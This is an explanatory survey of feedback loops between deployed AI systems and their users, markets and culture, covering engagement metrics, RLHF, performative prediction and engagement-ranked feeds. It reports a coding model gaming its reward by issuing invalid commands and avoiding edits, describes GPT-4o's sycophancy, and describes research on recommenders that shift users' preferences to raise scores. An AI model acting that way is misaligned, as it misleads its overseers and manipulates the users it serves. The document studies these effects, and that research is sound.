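# Feedback between deployed AI systems and the markets and cultures that reward them

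## What the feedback loop consists of

A feedback loop forms when a deployed AI system's outputs change the people or data that later shape that system or its successors. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, built a simple one. Its software labels a chatbot's answer engaging if the user writes back and unengaging if the user leaves. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used such labels to train a second model, which predicts whether an answer will keep the user talking. The next version of the chatbot drafted several answers to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score. The team left retraining the chatbot itself for later work, but users' responses to one version still helped determine which answers users of the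 next version saw.

A broader name for this is human-AI coevolution, which Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) define, in a paper of that title, as "a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other". They write mostly about recommenders, the systems that pick which posts, products or driving routes to show a person. A company trains its recommender on users' choices, the recommender influences what users choose next, and those choices go into the next round of training. The researchers acknowledge that librarians and television advertisements influenced choices too, but they think recommenders differ in how far they have spread, how closely their suggestions fit the individual, how complete a record the platforms keep, how fast companies can retrain them, and how many interactions are involved. The definition requires only mutual influence, so a system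 can coevolve with its users in this sense whether or not anything resembling natural selection is going on.

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and over 100 million pay for it, according to OpenAI figures that Bloomberg published in December 2026 and IT之家 reported in Chinese in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In February the weekly figure was just over 900 million. The number of paying users grew by roughly 70 per cent in those ten months, from 50 million consumers and 9 million business users. *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that the number doubled, but it compares the December total, which includes both groups, with February's consumers alone.

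Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and in autumn 2025 Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that these figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly count, because a person who opens an app once a month is a monthly user but, in most weeks, not a weekly one. All the counts come from the companies themselves.

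### The parts

The system consists of a model and a product. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The product is what people open on their phones. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that has run on many models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. A company can also change how its product behaves without changing the weights, as Chai did.

Between the users and the developer come the measurements. Developers cannot observe directly whether a conversation did somebody any good, so they count what they can. Irvine and colleagues define four such counts:

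- mean conversation length, which is the number of user messages divided by the number of sessions
- retry rate, the share of answers that users asked the chatbot to regenerate
- star rating, the share of rated answers that got at least a given number of stars
- retention, the share of users who come back on a given day after their first conversation, typically the thirtieth.

Retention is usually the signal companies care about most. It is also slow and expensive to collect, because the developer has to keep the same chatbot in front of the same people for a month. This is a large part of why quicker signals are attractive.

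Conversation length and retention are both forms of engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent or return visits. A gym that counts entries at its turnstile is measuring engagement. If the manager treats the count as a sign of how fit the members are, it becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity that somebody optimises in place of the thing they want. It may be quite a good proxy, because people who come often are probably fitter. But if the manager starts paying trainers a bonus for every entry, the trainers will encourage members to drop in for five minutes on the way home. The count will go up, and the manager will no longer be able to learn much about fitness from it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

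The same thing happens in AI training, without anyone having to intend it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of the programmers who use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases where the reward encouraged behavior that didn't help the programmer. Composer has to issue commands, for instance to read a file, and the training pipeline at first discarded any example with an invalid command. The model was therefore never penalized for invalid commands, and it learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so asking the programmer a clarifying question was safer than attempting a risky edit, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Engineers found both problems and changed the reward. Jackson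 and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulated test, because people who are trying to get something done will complain. They also say that a higher reward means a better model provided the reward captures what users want, but that condition is the hard part to meet.

Developers choose the measure, and their public accounts of that choice need careful reading. In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are also a form of engagement, so OpenAI rejected some engagement measures and kept another, arguably better one. Seven months later, when it announced a $122 billion funding round, OpenAI (2026) said that people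 spend four times as much time in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app. That figure need not be a training target, but its use in a funding announcement suggests that time spent still matters to investors.

Paying customers are a separate part of the loop because they are often not the users. Roughly one ChatGPT user in twelve pays. Businesses, which buy seats for their staff or build on OpenAI's models, supplied more than 40 per cent of the company's revenue by March 2026. Advertisers now pay too, and an advertising pilot reached annualized revenue of over $100 million within six weeks. An employer may want staff to spend less time on a task, and an advertiser may want more people to see a page, but the user may not want either of these things.

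The last part is the wider culture, which takes in everyone who writes, reads and talks, including people who have never opened a chatbot.

These parts act on AI systems by three routes. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a blog post may use all three in one afternoon. Pressing the thumbs-up button supplies a training signal, keeping the subscription helps decide which product survives, and publishing the post adds to the text that a later model may train on.

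### Training signals

The standard way to turn human judgements into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. People first compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict their marks. In a common version, the Bradley-Terry model, it gives each answer a score r and puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

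1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means A should win about 88 per cent of the time. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The process is a bit like training an apprentice cook with a taster. After enough tastings, a colleague can predict the taster's verdicts well enough to stand in for her, so the apprentice can keep practising when she is away.

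It matters whose preferences a model is trained on. In ordinary RLHF, the judges are annotators who follow written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, object that these annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. Their team at Meta instead used heart reactions from people chatting with Meta AI, because hearts were numerous enough, correlated with users returning, and were hard to misread. They describe hearts as a proxy for satisfaction. That caution is warranted because hearts reflect a small and selective sample of interactions. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and users often leave one as a friendly way of ending the conversation.

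OpenAI also trains later models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even if a user has opted out, giving a thumbs up or down can submit the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the customer agrees. Business customers, who bring in about two-fifths of the revenue, therefore supply few of these signals, and their influence has to come mainly through what they buy.

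A single conversation can produce a signal, but how soon that signal changes a model depends on the company. Cursor takes about five hours to turn programmers' reactions into rewards, compute new weights, run the result through a set of tests and release the new version. For Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours, a speed Cursor itself describes as unusual. ChatGPT has been updated less often. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and a year later Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the version in ChatGPT had received five major updates, or one every two to three months.

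### Survival and copying

Users also affect AI by staying or leaving, and customers by paying or not. Even when these choices don't change any model's weights, they change which models a company keeps running, which companies can afford to train the next one, and which features rivals think are worth copying.

The same measurement can be used to train a model and to decide whether to release it. Han and colleagues used their heart-predicting model as a reward in training, but also as a test that a new model could fail before release. OpenAI similarly shows a candidate version to a small share of users and compares their thumbs up and down, their side-by-side preferences between answers, and their patterns of use. A version that does badly may never reach the public, in which case users have helped select among finished versions without training any of them.

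GPT-4o's last months in ChatGPT show how the feedback loop works for a model already on the market. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had become attached to its eagerness to please, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026, partly because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day, according to the company. That figure is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks if OpenAI counted all users, since most were not paying and so could not choose GPT-4o. Part of what its admirers liked remained in later models. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with more ways to set how warm or enthusiastic the chatbot sounds.

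Between companies, the feedback works through money. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which computing power yields better models, better models yield better products, and products bring in users and revenue to spend on more computing power. In practice, investment runs well ahead of revenue. The $122 billion OpenAI raised equals about five years of revenue at the $2 billion a month it was earning in March 2026. Users and revenue also don't always grow together. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), relaying The Information, reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed in late 2025 after a backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition, while Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue thanks to its business customers.

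This route works over months to a couple of years. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT, including a brief period when it was unavailable. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was gone from ChatGPT by 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, though developers could still use it through the API.

### Text for later models

Before a chatbot learns from anyone's approval, its developer trains it to predict the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the sources as the public internet, material from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide. The public internet includes forums, blogs and posts. So if people use a chatbot to write what they post, or pick up its phrasing in their own writing, some of its output or phrasing can end up in the training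 data of its successors, even if nobody rates or buys anything.

Pedreschi and colleagues distinguish this loop from the RLHF one and call it autophagy, or self-eating. The worry is model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on earlier models' output lose accuracy and variety. OpenAI filters out spam and other material it does not want, and website owners can tell its crawler not to visit. But the company also deliberately generates some training text with its own models, for example where human data is sparse, and says it does so increasingly.

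This is the slowest of the routes. A blog post published today can affect only models whose developers have yet to collect the training data, and a shift in how a whole population writes would presumably take several model generations to show up in models. OpenAI does not say how long the gap between publication and training usually is.

That silence is typical, and it limits what outsiders can establish about any of the routes. Pedreschi and colleagues write that to follow a loop, researchers would need a record at each turn of what the system recommended, how users reacted, and when and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Researchers usually get data showing only what users chose at some moment, without the suggestions that came before, so they cannot distinguish what people wanted anyway from what the system had led them to want.

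## Learning from users whom the system has changed

If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank may charge her a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. If she defaults, the records the bank uses to train its next model will seem to confirm the old model's prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a case like this to introduce performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the outcomes it predicts. A traffic forecast is performative if drivers avoid the roads it marks as busy, and a recommender is performative if people come to like what it shows them.

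Developers usually respond by retraining on newer data. But once the new model is in use, it changes people's behaviour too, so the data change again. Perdomo and colleagues asked under what conditions repeated retraining settles on a stable model, and whether that model is any good.

### Chasing a moving target

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model, and D(θ) for the data that arise once somebody puts that model to use. A loss function ℓ gives a penalty for each wrong prediction. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

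PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z from D(θ)

In repeated retraining, the developer collects data under the current model, deploys the model that would have had the lowest average loss on those data, and starts again. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because no other model has a lower average loss on the data collected under it. An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk, meaning the average loss on the data that result from deploying it. Retraining may find a stable point, but it doesn't search for an optimal one, since in each round the developer doesn't account for how the new model will change the data.

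Suppose a bookshop forecasts the weekly sales of a novel, and puts out a bigger display when the forecast is higher. On average it sells 10 + εθ copies, where θ is the current forecast and ε is the number of extra copies it sells for each copy added to the forecast. If the shop measures its error by the squared difference, the best forecast is simply the average, so each new forecast equals average sales under the old one. Say it starts from a forecast of zero. With ε = 0.5, the forecasts run 10, 15, 17.5 and approach 20, which is the stable point because a forecast of 20 sells 20 copies. The distance to 20 halves each time. With ε = 1.2, they run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing. (A real shop would run out of customers, so the formula would stop holding at some point.)

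Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting.
- β, the smoothness of the loss, is a limit on how fast its slope can change when the data or the model change.

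Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the bookshop's forecasts converge if ε is below 1.

A system that breaks the condition may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app that sent nearly every driver down whichever road was clear the day before would have much the same problem.

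It is doubtful how much of this carries over to large neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their weights. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still states the theorem with the same three assumptions and no guarantee if any of them fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its weights, which seems more realistic because users respond to answers and never see the weights. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops ways to draw statistical conclusions during retraining. The latter two papers still aim at the stable point.

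Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. This is a strong assumption, because people remember past deployments. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that individuals, institutions and rival algorithms all keep adapting to deployed AI. For instance, when software starts to screen job applicants, candidates may rewrite their CVs and recruiters may change what they look for. A fixed benchmark doesn't adapt, so a good score on one may overstate how well a system will do in use. This is a position paper, and it doesn't measure the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use.

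### When the stable model is a poor one

In the bookshop, the stable forecast is also the best possible one, provided the week-to-week scatter in sales stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the two differ, using one kind of coin biased towards heads and another equally biased towards tails. Predicting a stronger bias makes the real bias stronger. If μ is the bias before anyone makes a prediction, the stable model predicts a bias of μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model predicts μ/(1 − 2ε).

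With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a heads-leaning coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time if left alone. The stable model predicts 75 per cent, and the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model predicts about 83 per cent, but the coin then lands heads only about 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its prediction pushes the coin further from even odds and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to the forecaster's error, not to whether the push is good for the person being predicted.

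The difference in that example is small, and Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points must lie near each other when the data respond weakly enough to the model. However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that the limit on this distance can be too loose to be useful. In a problem they constructed, the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ² and the only stable point is θ = 0. With γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.8, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ shrinks towards zero. But the risk is then −0.3θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, to the worst available model.

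Miller and colleagues recommend that developers estimate how a model will change the data and account for that when choosing one. This is sensible advice for a bank that wants to anticipate how applicants will game its rules. But if the data are people's tastes, a developer who follows it may choose the model that changes those tastes in the most convenient direction.

### Several loops at once

D(θ) covers every way in which a model's decisions can alter the data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, separate these by asking which part of the process a decision affects, and they checked their scheme against 27 papers. A bank's lending can involve all five of their loops:

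- **Sampling:** people from groups that the bank often turns down stop applying.
- **Individual:** getting a loan, or being refused one, changes a person's real ability to repay.
- **Feature:** a borrower who repays gets a higher credit score, which is what the bank sees.
- **Outcome:** a high interest rate makes default more likely.
- **ML model:** the bank learns who repays only from the people it lent to.

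Some of these loops have a strategic version, which Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, though they do not mean to imply malice. For example, an applicant may open extra credit lines to improve her score, even though this does not make her better able to repay.

The distinctions matter because loops that call for different remedies can look alike from outside. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users, of whom 496 belonged to a group with a high average interest in a certain item and 504 to a group with a low one. Users who were not recommended the item left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, only 89 users from the less interested group remained, though no user's interest had changed. In a second version, the recommendations did change users' interest in the item, making interested users more interested and the others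 less so. An analyst who saw only that the remaining users were keen on the item could not tell which had happened. Pagan and colleagues also point out that loops can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it.

### When a system gains from changing its users

A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions and so changes the data. It is a problem when the developer wanted the system to get better at predicting people and it made them more predictable instead.

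Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the system's score, revealed if the training method would lead a capable enough learner to that behaviour, and pursued if the learner does behave that way. If driving away unpredictable users would raise a recommender's score later, the incentive to do so is present, but training the recommender only on the next click may never reveal it.

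They built very small tests to find out what reveals such incentives. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes zero at the next step, which makes it trivial to predict. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. Another test is a game in which defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round but leaves the player worse off in the next. A learner that optimizes only for the current round should defect.

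Ordinary short-sighted learners nearly always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often began to sacrifice present performance for future gains, even though each learner was still short-sighted, because selection favoured learners whose earlier behaviour had made their present task easier. Even without such selection, a standard method called Q-learning failed the game in three of five runs. Its current move was usually the same as its last one, so it credited current cooperation with some of the reward that came from cooperating in the previous round.

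Another experiment tested the same effect in a toy news recommender, where showing an article raised interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also shifted faster and further, and usually only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the small tests but failed in the recommender.

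These were toy systems from 2020, and the shifts in the recommender were built in. But the point about selection seems likely to last. A company that keeps whichever version of its product brings back the most people is running a similar, slow selection process, even if each version learns only from immediate reactions.

### Making users easier to satisfy

The same incentive is easier to see when a system is trained for long-term results. Suppose a music app suggests ten songs a week to someone who likes a bit of everything and plays five of them. If the app suggests only one genre, he plays three a week for the first two weeks, but then he acquires the taste and plays nine a week after that. A system that maximises this week's plays will stick to the varied mix. Over ten weeks, however, the mix gets 50 plays and the single genre gets 78. If the developer trains the system on ten-week totals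 and it happens to try the single genre often enough, training will strengthen that behaviour, even if the system has no concept of taste and no intention to manipulate anyone.

An induced preference shift is a change in what users want that is caused by the system serving them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who chose more consistently if they held certain tastes, and who gradually adjusted their tastes to what they expected to see. A recommender with a long horizon moved most of them towards the same tastes, and one with a short horizon did so much less.

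The researchers wanted to flag such shifts before a company deploys a system. They first trained a model on past choices to predict how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. They then scored the items each user chose against three sets of tastes: those the user had at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed if the suggestions had been random. They call this last development "natural", as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Finally, they trained a recommender to do well on all three scores together.

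| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes after random suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the long-horizon system were the most engaged of the three groups, but with items that they would, on average, have valued at slightly below zero at the start. An engagement count alone would have ranked this system first. The penalty removed most of the shift and reduced engagement by an amount that Carroll and colleagues call slight. By their own figures, engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system, which a company that depends on engagement would not consider slight. A penalised recommender trained entirely on predicted users did almost as well on the combined score as one trained on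 the simulated population. This is encouraging because nobody would want to test manipulative systems on real people first.

Carroll and colleagues chose their set-up so that the incentive would show, and they acknowledge that real users may behave differently. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, built simulated users around several effects known from psychology, such as liking things more after seeing them often and growing used to pleasures. These effects produced distinctly different behaviour, so the result of such a simulation depends a good deal on which effects the researcher includes.

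It is also hard to say which shifts are bad. People who take up jazz because an app suggested it may be glad they did, but a penalty on every departure from "natural" tastes would still count against the app. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when its users' preferences can change. Each either allows influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be very useful. The same difficulty arises for chatbots trained on user ratings, since a chatbot can get better ratings by changing the users who give them.

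### People who take on a model's bias

A system can change people without gaining anything from it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. AI systems picked up biases from human data and amplified them, and people who interacted with these systems then became more biased themselves. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to AI systems exaggerating biases and partly to how people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of the influence.

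A model can amplify a bias when it is rewarded for agreeing with people. Suppose 55 of 100 people say that an ambiguous face looks sad. A model that has to give one answer, and scores a point whenever it agrees with a person, does best by answering "sad" every time, so a 55% majority among people becomes 100% of the model's answers. If someone who was undecided then defers to the model, and her judgement goes into the next set of training data, the majority in that data will be larger.

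These experiments are stronger evidence than the simulations because they involved real people. But they measured judgements, and a shift in how people judge a face is only indirect evidence that a recommender can change what they want.

### Why logs hide the effect, and what can reveal it

Suppose the bookshop with ε = 0.5 has reached its stable point. Each week it forecasts 20 copies and sells about 20. Its records would look the same if 20 people a week wanted the novel and the display made no difference. Another ten years of such records would not show which explanation is right, because the forecast never varies. Even the earlier weeks, when forecasts and sales rose together, are ambiguous, since the novel might have been getting more popular anyway.

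Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves a general version of this, with financial markets as the main case. In his model, the next outcome depends on past events plus β times the algorithm's action, where β is the strength of the feedback (unrelated to the smoothness β above). If the historical data come from a time when the algorithm took no action, every value of β fits them equally well, yet different values imply different errors once the algorithm starts to act. Historical data can also favour the wrong model. Schmitt compares a forecaster that follows a market signal fully with a cautious one that follows a quarter of it. The first always does better on historical data, but the cautious one does better when enough money trades on the forecasts and moves prices against them strongly enough.

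Krueger and colleagues recount a well-known example from medicine. In hospital data, pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others. They did better because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that treated them less because of their predicted low risk would have endangered them.

To measure the effect, somebody has to vary what the system does for reasons that have nothing to do with the people on the receiving end. A chain of bookshops could pick some branches at random and set up the display for a forecast of 12. If ε is 0.5, those branches will sell about 16 copies, and if the display has no effect they will sell about 20. Schmitt lists several ways of getting such variation:

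- showing different versions to randomly chosen users, as in an A/B test
- introducing a system in different places at different times, provided the order is unrelated to the outcome
- using an outside event that changes what the system does and affects the outcome in no other way
- running a simulator, if data on real responses have gone into calibrating it.

He proves that when actions are randomised and the response is simple and linear, the estimate of the feedback improves with the number of observations, as in ordinary statistical problems. If the algorithm's actions barely affect the outcome, historical data may be enough without an experiment.

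The choice of comparison group also matters. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework assumes a model is always deployed, so it cannot define the effect of deploying one at all. An A/B test between two recommenders has the same limitation. It can show which one changes people more, but both may change them a great deal, and detecting that would require a group with no recommender or a random one.

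A short test may also miss effects that are delayed or indirect. Curmei gives the example of a researcher who follows an algorithm's suggestion to a paper outside her usual circle. The paper introduces her to authors she did not know, and over the following years she finds and cites more of their work on her own. Counting clicks on suggestions would attribute only one of these papers to the algorithm. If a company also trains a single model on data from both arms of a test, the comparison group will soon be using a system that has learned from the people in the other arm. To measure the whole loop, the company would have to keep the groups' models and training data separate for as long as it takes people to change.

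## Ranking by engagement on social media and video platforms

When someone opens Facebook, X or TikTok, the platform has far more posts to show her than she has time to see, so it has to rank them. Most large platforms do this mainly by predicting what she will engage with. Her reactions become data for the next predictions, creating a feedback loop that repeats many times a day.

### How a post gets its place

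The platform first narrows an enormous number of posts to a manageable set of candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users liked. This step has to be quick, so it usually relies on cruder methods than the later steps. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, notes that platforms with huge numbers of users need several such filtering stages, each with its own algorithm, and that the whole pipeline is much harder to analyse than any one stage.

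For each candidate, a model then predicts how likely she is to take various actions. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. These included replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The platform combines the predictions into a single score:

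score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is that action's weight in the score. The platform puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed, often after applying extra rules, for instance to stop one topic from filling the screen.

Suppose there are two candidates, a friend's wedding photo and a complaint about parking fines. A like has a weight of 1.

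| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 30% | 2% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Parking complaint | 10% | 8% | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The photo ranks first under the lower weight, but the complaint ranks above it under the higher one. The order flips when a comment is worth about 3.3 likes, even though the posts and the user haven't changed.

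The platform logs what she does next. If she comments on the complaint, the retrained model will probably rate her as more likely to comment on similar posts. The logs contain very little about posts she never scrolled down to, just as a bank doesn't learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Retraining changes the predicted probabilities, but people at the company generally choose how much weight each one gets, often after A/B tests of what keeps users coming back.

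### Changes of metric at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube used to rank videos largely by clicks, which rewarded titles and thumbnails that attracted viewers, and creators learned to make misleading ones. In 2012 the company began to rank by watch time instead. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but the company kept the change. Misleading thumbnails became less effective because people who felt cheated left within seconds. Creators also had a reason to make longer videos, whether or not the subject needed it, because someone who gives up halfway through a twenty-minute video has still watched for longer than someone who finishes a four-minute one.

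In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people, over passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Under the new formula, a like earned a post one point and a substantial comment earned thirty, according to internal documents the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. But people also comment on things that make them angry. Some European political parties told Facebook that they had started posting more negative material because of the change. Parties may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their tone, and their complaints don't measure how much the whole platform changed. Still, their account closely matches the mechanism in the table above, in which publishers notice which posts do well and make more like them.

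### When people watch more than they want to

Ranking by engagement assumes that people engage with what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that relies on this assumption to a party host who refills a crisp bowl because it is empty, when the guest who emptied it may have been hoping that somebody would take it away.

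In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and only the considered side's benefit counts. After each item, the impulsive side may go straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the considered side decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while the considered side is still interested.
- W is the value of spending that time on something else.
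- q, the span, is the chance after each item that the considered side's interest lasts.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side.

If the user visits at all, the averages for a session are

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time she is glad to be there. The second covers the time after she has had enough but keeps scrolling, when she gains nothing and loses W per item.

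With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and no moreishness, she looks at 5 items on average and gains 5. If the platform finds content that holds her considered interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.9, she looks at 10 items and gains 10. If it instead finds content that is more moreish, so that p rises to 0.8 while q stays at 0.8, she looks at 9 items and gains 1. Sessions get much longer in both cases, so the platform can't tell from session length alone which kind of content it has found. Once p passes about 0.83, her benefit from visiting would be negative and she would stop, so the company would see months of longer sessions and then lose one of its heaviest users.

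This matters for companies that rely on return visits as a better measure than time spent. In the model, people keep coming back as long as the benefit is above zero, so return visits would not drop if the benefit fell from 5 to 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that is trying to make its users happy but has misread their behaviour, so the problem would remain even if the platform stopped caring about profit. In their model, moreish content can still benefit users. If it also has more value for the considered side, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point, beyond which more engagement no longer means more benefit. One might object to leaving the impulsive side out of the measure of benefit, since a person can reasonably think that an evening of silly videos was well spent. The model shows what could happen, but finding out how moreish real feeds are requires experiments.

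### How creators adapt

A change in ranking affects what creators produce as well as what the platform picks, which makes the problem harder. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game in which each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. The platform recommends the most engaging item that wouldn't make the user leave.

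For example, suppose a recommendation is worth £100 to a creator. A unit of quality costs £1 and benefits the user by 1, while a unit of clickbait costs 10p and harms the user by 0.5. Each unit of either adds 1 to engagement. One creator spends £50 on quality, which gives an engagement score of 50 and a user benefit of 50. A rival spends £50 on quality and £10 on 100 units of clickbait. Her score is 150, so she gets the recommendation, but the user's net benefit is zero, which is just enough to keep him from leaving. The first creator would have to spend £150 to match her score with quality alone, which is more than the recommendation is worth.

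In a model by Immorlica and colleagues, quality and clickbait rise together once creators have settled on their best strategies, because a creator who adds clickbait without adding quality will lose the user. In some versions of the model, making clickbait more expensive reduces the quality of what people see, since creators who use less clickbait need less quality to make up for it. In others, users would be better off with random recommendations, and the platform would get more engagement by ranking for quality. The comparison with ranking for quality is idealised because platforms can't observe quality directly.

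The evidence that real creators behave this way is thin. Immorlica and colleagues used survey data on Twitter to check whether tweets that readers rated as angrier also got more likes. They did, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, which makes them a doubtful measure of quality, so the result may mean only that anger attracts likes.

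Generated images and video could change what creators or platforms can supply. Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora, both launched in September 2025, offered feeds of AI-generated clips. A platform that can make clips on demand doesn't have to wait for someone to upload one that suits a particular user's weaknesses. But generation may make good videos easier to make as well as bad ones. The audits and experiments described below cover posts that mostly came from people, so they can't show which effect is larger.

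### What Twitter's ranking picked out

A feed may be full of angry posts because the user chose to follow angry people. To separate the algorithm's effect from such choices, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

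The differences below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the algorithmic feed was angrier than about 68 per cent of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
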